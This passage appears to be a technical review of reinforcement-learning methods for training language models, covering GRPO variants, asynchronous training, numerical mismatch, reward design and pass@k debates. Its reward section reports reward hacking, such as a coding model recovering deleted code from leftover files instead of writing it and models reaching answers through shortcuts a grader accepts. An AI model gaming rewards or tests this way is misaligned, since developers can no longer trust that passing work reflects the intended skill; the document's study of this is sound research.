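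The best way to handle length depends on the baseline. In NVIDIA's *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample each question only once and subtract the average reward of the whole batch. When they gave every token equal weight, as DAPO does, training failed. Failed responses were longer than successful ones, so penalties outweighed rewards, and responses lengthened until 45.3% hit the length limit. Training stayed stable when they averaged within each rollout first. They suggest that group methods may avoid the problem because attempts at the same question tend to have similar lengths. With the same loss, data and total number of rollouts, their batch average came within half a point of a Dr. GRPO-style group average, so the group seems less essential than GRPO's name suggests.

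### One advantage for every token

GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO all compute one advantage for each rollout and apply it to every token the model wrote. Suppose the model is asked to add the primes below 20, which sum to 77. If it counts 1 as a prime, spots the error and goes on to reach 77, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. If it lists all eight primes correctly but slips on the last addition, training makes the correct list less likely.

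Training works anyway because the same step turns up in many rollouts. In the group with two successes at +1.73 and six failures at −0.58, the net effect on a step is the sum of these values over the rollouts that contain it, ignoring differences in length and context. If all eight traces begin by restating the question, the values cancel. A mistake that appears in one success and five failures gets +1.73 − 2.89 = −1.15, so it becomes less likely. If a pointless detour appears in both successes and only one failure, it gets 3.46 − 0.58 = +2.89, and training strongly reinforces it. Such accidents should average out over many groups, but training will keep reinforcing any habit that regularly accompanies success, whether or not it helps.

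The software around a coding agent often responds to a badly formed command by giving the model a hint and letting it continue. If the rollout then succeeds, training rewards the bad command too. Snowflake ran into this problem and changed the rules so that a rollout ended with zero reward at its first invalid command. The model's score then rose to 74.5% on a test set of 160 tasks, all of which it could already solve at least once in four attempts, before format errors brought it down. The remaining errors had gone undetected because the program that read the commands repaired many of them without reporting it. When Snowflake fed 13 deliberately malformed commands through four public training frameworks, most still ran. Snowflake stopped the collapse by checking the model's raw tokens, before any repair.

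GRPO also penalizes useful steps in failed rollouts, giving a sound calculation the same negative advantage as the error that made the attempt fail. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Under GRPO, the model stopped using Python within about 200 training steps. Under their own method, it still made 3.25 Python calls per rollout at step 600 and scored 37.0% on average, compared with 30.3% under GRPO. The shared penalty is a plausible cause, but the two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

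*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* builds on findings that a few pivotal tokens often decide whether an attempt succeeds. When the current model is much more confident in a token than a previously trained version of it would be, the method has the trained version choose a token there instead. This steers the rollout at the pivotal points but still relies on a final reward. Graders that score individual steps address the problem more directly, and are part of the choice of reward.

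### Training on rollouts from older weights

The policy gradient is an average over rollouts from the current weights. On-policy training follows this exactly by sampling a batch, updating the weights once, then discarding the batch and sampling again. *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, Hugging Face's review of 16 open-source libraries, describes how the trainer in a synchronous system can't begin its calculation until every rollout in the batch has finished. When rollouts run as long as Microsoft AI's did in software engineering, the slowest one can leave a lot of hardware idle.

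Asynchronous training removes the barrier. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a setup in which one set of machines generates rollouts continuously while another updates the weights as soon as enough rollouts have arrived, then sends out the new weights without stopping generation. inclusionAI's open-source system *AReaL* achieved a 2.77-fold speedup this way in June 2025.

The drawback is that training becomes off-policy. If version 100 of the weights generated a rollout and the trainer uses it to update version 104, the weight lag is four. In the molecule-design project, new weights reach the machines in the middle of a rollout, so different versions of the model may generate different turns of the same rollout. That project allows a lag of at most two updates.

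Importance sampling corrects for the lag by weighting each token by GRPO's ratio r, its probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose the model started the list with 2 in 25% of rollouts under the old weights and would do so in 40% under the current weights. A token "2" then gets a weight of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and a token "1" gets 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. In the toy model where starting with 2 guarantees success, the weighted average reward of the old rollouts is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40, which equals the current model's success rate.

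Weighting individual tokens is an incomplete correction for a trace of thousands of tokens. Hu and colleagues explain that it corrects for the choice of each token but not for the text that precedes it. The old weights generated that text, and the current model might seldom produce it. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens would in principle correct for this too, but the product is very unstable. A thousand tokens with ratios of 1.01 give a weight of about 21,000, and a thousand with ratios of 0.99 give about 0.00004. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, find that with very stale rollouts a small fraction of samples comes to dominate the updates. Clipping extreme ratios stabilizes training but, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, biases the update.

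Token-level weights are therefore an approximation, which is good when the drift summed over the rollout is small. Hu and colleagues bound the error by a quantity that grows with the square of that sum. If the drift per token stays the same, doubling the length of a rollout quadruples the worst-case error, which is a concern for agents that work through hundreds of turns.

One remedy is to measure how far the model's probabilities have moved and discard the whole rollout if the average change across it is too large. With this filter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four updates, and its average accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Without the filter, accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 updates. Discarding individual tokens instead of whole rollouts led to collapse near update 1,200, so a trial of a few hundred updates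 would have missed both problems.

### When the same weights give different probabilities

Even with no lag, the rollouts may not be quite on-policy, because the program that generates text and the one that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token. This numerical mismatch made Microsoft AI's early runs collapse.

The mismatch between the training and inference programs comes from rounding. A language model performs an enormous number of additions, and the two programs group them differently, which can change the rounded result. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a Google engineering post, gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. Near 2.0, the format can only represent numbers about 0.0156 apart. If half that amount is added to 2.0, the result rounds back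 to 2.0, and adding it a second time does the same. If the two halves are added to each other first, their total is large enough to reach the next number.

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the discrepancy is small for each token but accumulates over long rollouts. It can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a rounding difference may send a token to a different subnetwork. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, show that token-level training is a valid approximation only when both the discrepancy and the lag are small. They credit much of the stability of mixture-of-experts training to routing replay, which makes the trainer reuse the routes recorded during the rollout.

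Developers first treated the mismatch as another kind of lag and corrected it with importance weights. Several open-source libraries adopted a version from Yao, Liu and colleagues that caps those weights. But NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* reports that when rollouts were generated with 8-bit numbers and the trainer used 16-bit numbers, importance sampling narrowed the resulting gap in accuracy without closing it. Using 8-bit numbers for both generation and training reduced the disagreement between the two, though using 16-bit numbers for both reduced it further.

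The other approach is to make the two programs compute the same probabilities. Google's engineers made them bit-for-bit identical by fixing the order of the additions in both programs and having the trainer reuse the generator's forward calculation. Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, had argued in September that eliminating the mismatch was impractical because it would slow generation too much. He traces the instability to a persistent bias that builds up with every step, and adds a term to the update to cancel that bias. On models of up to 30 billion parameters, this correction matched or beat importance sampling when the generator used low-precision numbers.

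Later measurements weaken Ryabinin's premise. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact agreement reduced generation speed on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 8.7%, which few developers would call prohibitive. But developers who generate in low precision to save money would still need a correction like his, because they can't have exact agreement with a high-precision trainer.

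Small fixes to the surrounding system also improved Snowflake's training. Its Qwen model keeps an internal state that changes with every token, and storing that state at full precision in both programs more than halved their disagreement. Snowflake also recomputed cached results after each weight update, so that no token depended on calculations from old weights. At first, one machine had 186 requests waiting while others had eight, and the stalled rollouts grew too old to use. After Snowflake spread the work more evenly, discarded rollouts fell from 27 per update to less than one. Together the changes raised the reward on the 160 test tasks from about 80% to about 96%, where it stayed.

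### REINFORCE Zero and Forge V2.0

In November 2026, NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact combined exact numerical agreement with asynchronous training in a method called REINFORCE Zero. Shen and colleagues explain that weight lag changes the model's probabilities smoothly, which plain importance sampling can handle, while numerical mismatch fluctuates and importance sampling only partly corrects it. Without the mismatch, handling the lag requires neither clipping nor a filter that discards rollouts.

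REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates, learned at a lag of 64, and completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training. The lag of 64 was for agents using tools, while the mathematics runs had lags of 2 and 8, so the 20,000 updates were not necessarily made at lag 64. The synchronous training in the speed comparison also used the aligned software, which is somewhat slower than the fastest unaligned software. The model learns 2.40 times as much per hour only if a step on old rollouts improves it as much as a step on fresh ones.

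Jian Hu of NVIDIA worked on both REINFORCE Zero and FlashREINFORCE, but only FlashREINFORCE had to filter out some rollouts to keep improving. This may be because part of the drift its filter caught came from rounding rather than lag. If so, some of the safeguards in recent algorithms compensate for a software fault that engineers can now fix directly.

*Forge V2.0* (2026), posted on December 4 by the Chinese company MiniMax, describes the reinforcement learning system behind the company's open-weight model M4. MiniMax built the system to train models of 3 trillion parameters, with contexts of a million tokens, on clusters of 10,000 AI chips. The flagship model in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from May, had 229.9 billion parameters, about a thirteenth as many.

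## What earns the reward

GRPO and similar algorithms train a model to increase the score its grader returns, which may not measure what the developer wants. The grader may be a program that checks the result, a model that scores each step or the whole response, or a calculation on the model's own samples. Many recipes add several of these rewards together.

### Answers, tests and proofs

DeepSeek gave equal weight to R1-Zero's rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. If each is worth 1, a correctly formatted rollout earns 2 if it ends in the right answer, 77, and 1 if it ends in 78. Once every rollout in a group earns the format reward, GRPO cancels it out by subtracting the group's mean, and only correctness makes a difference.

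An answer check compares a model's answer with a stored one, and it can be wrong in both directions. Li and colleagues note that rule-based checkers sometimes reject equivalent answers, as a search for "77" would reject "seventy-seven". The check also accepts a right answer however the model reached it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often leading models reach correct answers through shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. Depending on the model, shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers. They appeared in 2.2% of solutions to ordinary problems, but in 37.4% of solutions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. These figures come from a model judge. On 300 solutions labelled by specialists, the judge missed about four in ten of the shortcuts, but it also wrongly flagged enough sound solutions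 that its overall shortcut rate of 32.4% was close to the specialists' 35.2%.

One of Ren and colleagues' examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the model used a search instead of the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer is correct. A developer should reward this rollout if the aim is correct factorisations but not if the aim is to teach number theory, and an answer check would reward it in both cases.

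Unit tests check a program's behavior only on the inputs someone thought to test. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about the coding company Cursor's 2026 model, describes a way to mass-produce coding tasks graded by unit tests. An agent receives a working codebase with many tests and deletes one feature, leaving the rest functional. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and that feature's tests supply the reward. The model sometimes recovered the deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it.

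Tests also don't measure readability, communication or anything else that doesn't change the program's output. For the previous model, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists extra rewards for coding style and communication, and a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor added more rewards and penalties when new behaviors appeared during training, such as when the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

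A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, is stricter because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A formal proof that the primes below 20 add up to 77 can't include 1 by accident. But a developer can still state the problem incorrectly. If they defined a prime as a positive whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself, 1 would qualify, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that the sum is 78.

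### One trace, two verdicts

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores the steps leading to it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the process reward as a sum over steps, R = Σ r_t, where r_t depends on the question and the reasoning up to step t.

Suppose that in one rollout a model includes 1 in its list of primes and adds correctly as far as 59. It then computes 59 + 19 as 77 instead of 78, so its two errors cancel. In a second rollout, the model lists the eight primes correctly and adds correctly as far as 58, but gets the last addition wrong and answers 76. If the list counts as one step and each addition as another, the first rollout has nine steps and the second has eight.

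| Grading rule | Two errors, answer 77 | One slip, answer 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 0 |
| Share of steps correct in themselves | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Share of steps before the first mistake | 0 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Equal mix of the first and third rules | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The outcome reward reinforces the lucky rollout, which has the worse reasoning. Both process rules score the other rollout higher, though the second still gives the lucky one 0.78. If the outcome and process scores are weighted equally, the lucky rollout still ranks first. The process score would need more than 53% of the weight to reverse the order.

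### From step labels back to outcomes

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first large comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. A model trained on its own attempts that reached the right answer got 23.5% of test problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for one that imitated human solutions. The models differed more in how often they reached a correct answer through a faulty step. The lowest rate the researchers highlight for models trained directly on final answers is 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for their best step-trained model. Much of that gap came from the human solutions, however. A model that first imitated them and then trained on final answers had a rate of 3.7% when a reward model picked among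 its samples.

OpenAI then collected step labels on a much larger scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to choose among many solutions to each problem. The reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, which would put both rollouts in the table near zero. Its choices were right on 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. OpenAI used the scores to select answers, but not to train the model that wrote the solutions.

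Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have found substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step many times and scores the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. If one continuation in eight does, the step scores 0.125. LeanPRM itself uses labels from the Lean checker to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

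DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that DeepSeek did so because, outside neat arithmetic, it is hard to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step is right. DeepSeek also found that using a model to judge steps leads to reward hacking and that the judge needs retraining. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that a learned judge of steps brings back the weaknesses developers avoided by having a program check the answer.

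Small models may still benefit from step-level rewards. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school problems. It reached 63.7% accuracy when the reward was the share of steps that matched a reference solution, and 53.8% when only the answer counted. A mix with 10% of the weight on steps did worse than either, at 49.3%. The abstract also credits step rewards with better reasoning, but on a 45-question sample, only 22% of the step-trained model's traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% under outcome rewards and 60% under a mix with 90% of the weight on steps. The step-trained model also wrote the longest chains. Its advantage in accuracy may come partly from the reference solutions, which give the grader far more information than a final number does.

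*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the process scores of wrong rollouts only with one another, because these scores can favour fluent traces that end in a wrong answer. If three wrong rollouts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the method subtracts their average and leaves +0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the best of them still gets some credit but the group as a whole gains nothing.

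Most published recipes for training large models base the reward on the final result. DeepSeek trained R1 this way on reasoning problems. Cursor's Composer 2 can pause during a long task, summarise its work and continue from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so if a summary omits a vital detail and the task then fails, training makes that summary less likely.

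### Textual hints in Composer 2.5

A single reward at the end of a long, successful rollout does little to discourage one bad decision along the way. For example, a coding agent might call a tool that doesn't exist, receive a "Tool not found" error, and still finish the job after hundreds of valid calls.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a correction at the point of the mistake. If the model calls an unavailable tool, for example, the training software inserts a short hint into the context at that turn, a reminder with a list of the available tools. It then runs the same model with the hint in context. The hinted model gives the unavailable tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. The software trains the model to match these probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout.

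This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with a hint added to its context. It needs no numerical score for the step, but something must find the mistake and write a useful hint, and the model must already behave better when given the hint. Cursor used the method on coding style and communication as well as tool calls, but has not separately reported how much the hints contributed.

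### Learned reward models

For tasks that no program can check, a learned reward model scores responses by predicting which one a judge would prefer. To train one for R1, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the lengths of winning and losing responses similar overall, so that the reward model would not learn to give higher scores to long ones. This left 66,000 pairs.

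The standard formula for such models gives the predicted chance that response A beats response B as 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s is the score. If one explanation of opportunity cost scores 1.5 and another 0.5, the judge has a predicted 73% chance of preferring the first. The score measures how closely a response resembles those that won earlier comparisons, so a confident explanation with a subtle economic error may well score highly if the judge tended to overlook such errors.

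DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final response alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 labelled examples, scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric breaks a vague judgement into separate items. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has a model write a rubric for each request. A judge then marks each item "yes", "part" or "no", and the software combines the marks by weight. For a request to explain opportunity cost, the items might be a correct definition (weight 3), a worked example (weight 2) and a warning about a common confusion (weight 1). If "part" counts as half, an answer with a correct definition, a partial example and no warning earns (3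 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67.

Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, a judge should be able to decide each item separately, and the items should still distinguish between acceptable answers. A model should not be able to satisfy an item with a template, keywords or length alone. A rubric doesn't measure qualities that its items leave out, so a dull explanation with all the required parts can get full marks.

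Developers often combine the judge with program checks. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), which trains models to build web applications, first checks that the response contains extractable code, then that the code has no serious faults and looks able to run. Only applications that pass get a rubric score between 0.2 and 1, and those that fail earn less. Alibaba's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines rubric scores with program checks in a ratio of nine to one, and credits the checks with limiting reward hacking. The judge may also need training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models apply each rubric to sample responses, and a smaller judge earns a reward for matching their median score.

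Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) at Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, applied the method to tool use in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 3,000 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each rubric item as pass or fail, and the reward was the share of essential items passed. In one sample task, the model must compare the number of billing complaints in two periods, find a support agent's last login, and compute customer feedback rates. In the example rollout, it found the login but got the complaint numbers wrong and looked for customer feedback in a stock-price tool.

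| Result on the MCP Atlas benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of rubric items | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

With partial credit, a rollout that completes three of five essential steps earns 0.6 instead of 0. GRPO can then learn from groups in which no attempt fully succeeds, and Dumitru and colleagues say most batches would otherwise have produced no signal. This could plausibly explain the gains, but they compare the trained model only with its starting point, not with one trained on all-or-nothing rewards. The gains could come as much from the 3,000 well-matched practice tasks as from the rubrics. Scale also sells data of this kind.

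### Rewards without outside labels

Some methods do without a stored answer or an outside judge. They reward agreement among a model's own samples, as TTRL does, or the model's confidence in what it wrote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why these rewards have a limit. If a fraction p of attempts reaches the most common answer, and the developer rewards that answer until training converges, the new fraction is

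p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, a share of 60% rises to 80%, and a second round raises it to 92%. Real updates cover only part of that distance, but they go the same way. The formula is the same whether the most common answer is right or wrong.

In their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on votes at first worked as well as training on true answers. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong votes, which suggests that those votes cause the collapse. He and colleagues also saw no collapse in 600 steps when they trained on 128 or fewer problems, but training on 512 or more did collapse. *Collective Dynamics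 of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to shared weights, through which mistaken certainty on some problems spreads to others.

Confidence rewards have side effects. One version rewards the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003, so the model learns to write very little. Another version rewards low average uncertainty per token, and the model learns to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict.

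*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the structure of the reasoning instead. It groups the steps of a trace by similarity, so that calculations might form one group and checks another, and links two groups wherever the trace passes between them. The reward doesn't depend on the answer. It is C/2 + 1/(1 + L), where C measures how often a group's neighbours also link to each other and L is the average number of links needed to get from one group to another. A trace that moves between planning, calculating and checking in every combination has C = 1 and L = 1, and earns the maximum of 1. One that goes from planning to calculating to checking and stops has C = 0 and L = 4/3, and earns 0.43.

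Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 72.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.7% after training on true answers and 64.5% before either kind of training. The half-point difference is too small to rank the two methods. The model could already reason at length, and the result suggests much of its gain from reinforcement learning did not require knowing which answers were right.

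He and his colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model that proposes prime factors can multiply them to see whether they give the original number. In their early tests of such self-verification, models improved steadily without the collapse.

### Length penalties

Long rollouts cost money, so developers often reduce the reward for length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each thousand tokens subtracts 0.05. A correct rollout of 30,000 tokens then earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a wrong one of 2,000 tokens earns 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Training would favour the wrong answer here, and would do so whenever the wrong rollout is more than 20,000 tokens shorter than the correct one.

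Cursor's penalty for Composer 2 grows more slowly as a rollout gets longer:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If x is measured in thousands of tokens, with k = 1, q = 0.5 and the same weight of 0.05, the penalty for the first few tokens barely changes, but the penalty on the long rollout falls from 1.5 to 0.46. The correct answer now earns 0.54 and the wrong one −0.07. Cursor's reason for the curve is that extra effort matters more on a task that needs a few tool calls than on one that needs hundreds. With q above 1, the penalty also cannot exceed a fixed limit, so a developer can choose a weight at which no wrong answer scores higher than a right one.

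Even a small length penalty has a strong effect under GRPO when all the attempts in a group fail. The rewards then differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation turns slight differences into large advantages. The shortest attempt gets the largest advantage, so the model learns to write short answers to problems it can't yet solve. A developer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to correct rollouts.

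### What makes a domain trainable

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI had improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding, although both have results that are easy to check. He argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator they can reset. Current training needs an enormous number of attempts, so AI will improve slowly in a domain that allows only a few, even if every result is clear.

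Coding meets both conditions. Tests check the result, and a repository can be copied as often as necessary. Cursor's training system can start more than 500 isolated machines per second in each cluster. It can also save or duplicate a machine mid-task, including its memory.

Tasks in ordinary software meet the first condition more easily than the second. A program can confirm that an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout. Developers therefore build copies of common applications, which Patel describes as slow manual work that better coding models should eventually take over. Qwen-AgentWorld suggests an alternative, a language model that predicts what an application would return. An agent can repeat a task in a simulated shop as often as needed, but it learns the simulator's mistakes along with the real shop's behaviour.

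Essay writing is the opposite case. A model can easily write a thousand essays on one prompt without resetting anything, but there is no reliable way to check them. A rubric or a learned reward model makes training possible, but the model then learns to write essays that score well by that standard. If the goal is to change readers' minds over several months, the task is no longer repeatable either. Patel's own examples of this kind include building a business and winning an election.

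FlashREINFORCE's success with one attempt per question weakens one part of his argument, because it shows that identical starting points are more a convenience than a necessity, at least in mathematics. The stronger part, the need for a great many attempts, still holds, since nobody can found a million companies to see which ones succeed.

The tasks must also stay suitably difficult. As Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Patel notes that the labs hope skills learned in repeatable environments will carry over to domains without such environments, but he considers this an open question.

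### The trade in environments

Labs buy many of their environments. A November 2026 report in the newsletter ChinaTalk gives the example of a vendor that sells a working copy of PowerPoint with a rubric for good slides, which management consultants or designers may have helped write. For coding, vendors buy companies' private repositories, whose histories contain both the bugs and the engineers' fixes.

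Vendors have good reason to sell environments quickly and widely, because each additional sale costs almost nothing and an environment loses value as models improve. According to ChinaTalk, American labs pay up to four or five times as much for exclusive rights, and American companies sell Chinese labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training data, including environments. A lab that buys an environment its competitors have already used also saves the computation needed to test whether it works.

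## Whether training on rollouts adds abilities or selects among existing ones

After reinforcement learning, R1-Zero solved far more AIME problems on the first attempt than its base model had. Training may have given it the ability to solve problems the base model could not solve at all, or it may have made success common on problems the base model already solved once in every fifty or hundred attempts. Researchers can't tell which from one attempt per problem, so they let the base model try each problem hundreds of times and check whether it ever succeeds.

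### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or 0.6%, so its pass@256 is 99.4%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 percentage points and pass@256 by less than one.

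A benchmark's pass@k score is an average over problems, and training can raise it at k = 1 while lowering it at large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which the base model solves 30% and 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

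pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With ten attempts, two of them correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no success, so pass@3 is 53%. Putting 0.2 into the simpler formula would give 49%, and that shortcut gives too low a figure on average.

### The argument for selection

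In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to argue that RLVR only selects among existing abilities. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions trained with GRPO, with correctness as the only reward. They used six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems to the AIME. The largest k was 128 on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME and one other competition.

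The trained models scored higher than the base models at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The same pattern appeared on the AIME with two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, and in models trained for programming and for geometry problems with pictures.

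Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, and tested the model at several checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Step 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
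| Step 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Step 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Two models with the same pass@256 could solve different problems, so the argument also depends on comparing them problem by problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model missed.

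Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on reasoning traces that the trained model had written. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. The base model's perplexity on these traces was similar to its perplexity on its own more typical traces, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces stayed well above its base model at every k.

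Even if the training only selected among existing abilities, it was far from complete. The base model solved 69.1% of the Omni-MATH test problems at least once in 256 attempts, but after training with any of six algorithms, a single attempt succeeded less than 29% of the time.

### Guesses, budgets and exceptions

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would find the right one within 1,024 tries on 64% of the problems. Guessing probably also helps base models more than trained ones, because base models give more varied wrong answers.

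Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the grade-school benchmark, the base model had answered 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound trace. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model had answered seven of the hardest of these, and five of the six that the readers could judge had a sound trace. These numbers are small, but the programming results support them, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing may inflate the base models' curves on the AIME, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

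The choice of k is harder to settle. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution, so no finite experiment can show that a problem is beyond a model. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that a thousand attempts is within practical limits. The point where the base model catches up also varies. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four years of AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. The trained version was at least eight points ahead up to k = 64, but the two were level at k = 256, with 61.4% and 61.6%, so stopping at 64 attempts would have suggested that training had expanded the model's abilities.

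*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, leaving little to discover. This is plausible, but models given ordinary reinforcement learning often still outperform their starting models at 32 attempts, which is a reason for caution about the pass@32 result.

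The perplexity evidence is the weakest part of the case for selection. It rests on two AIME problems, and because perplexity averages over tokens, it can hide the few that matter. A single token that the base model would choose once in a thousand times raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token trace by less than 1%, but makes the base model a thousand times less likely to write that trace.

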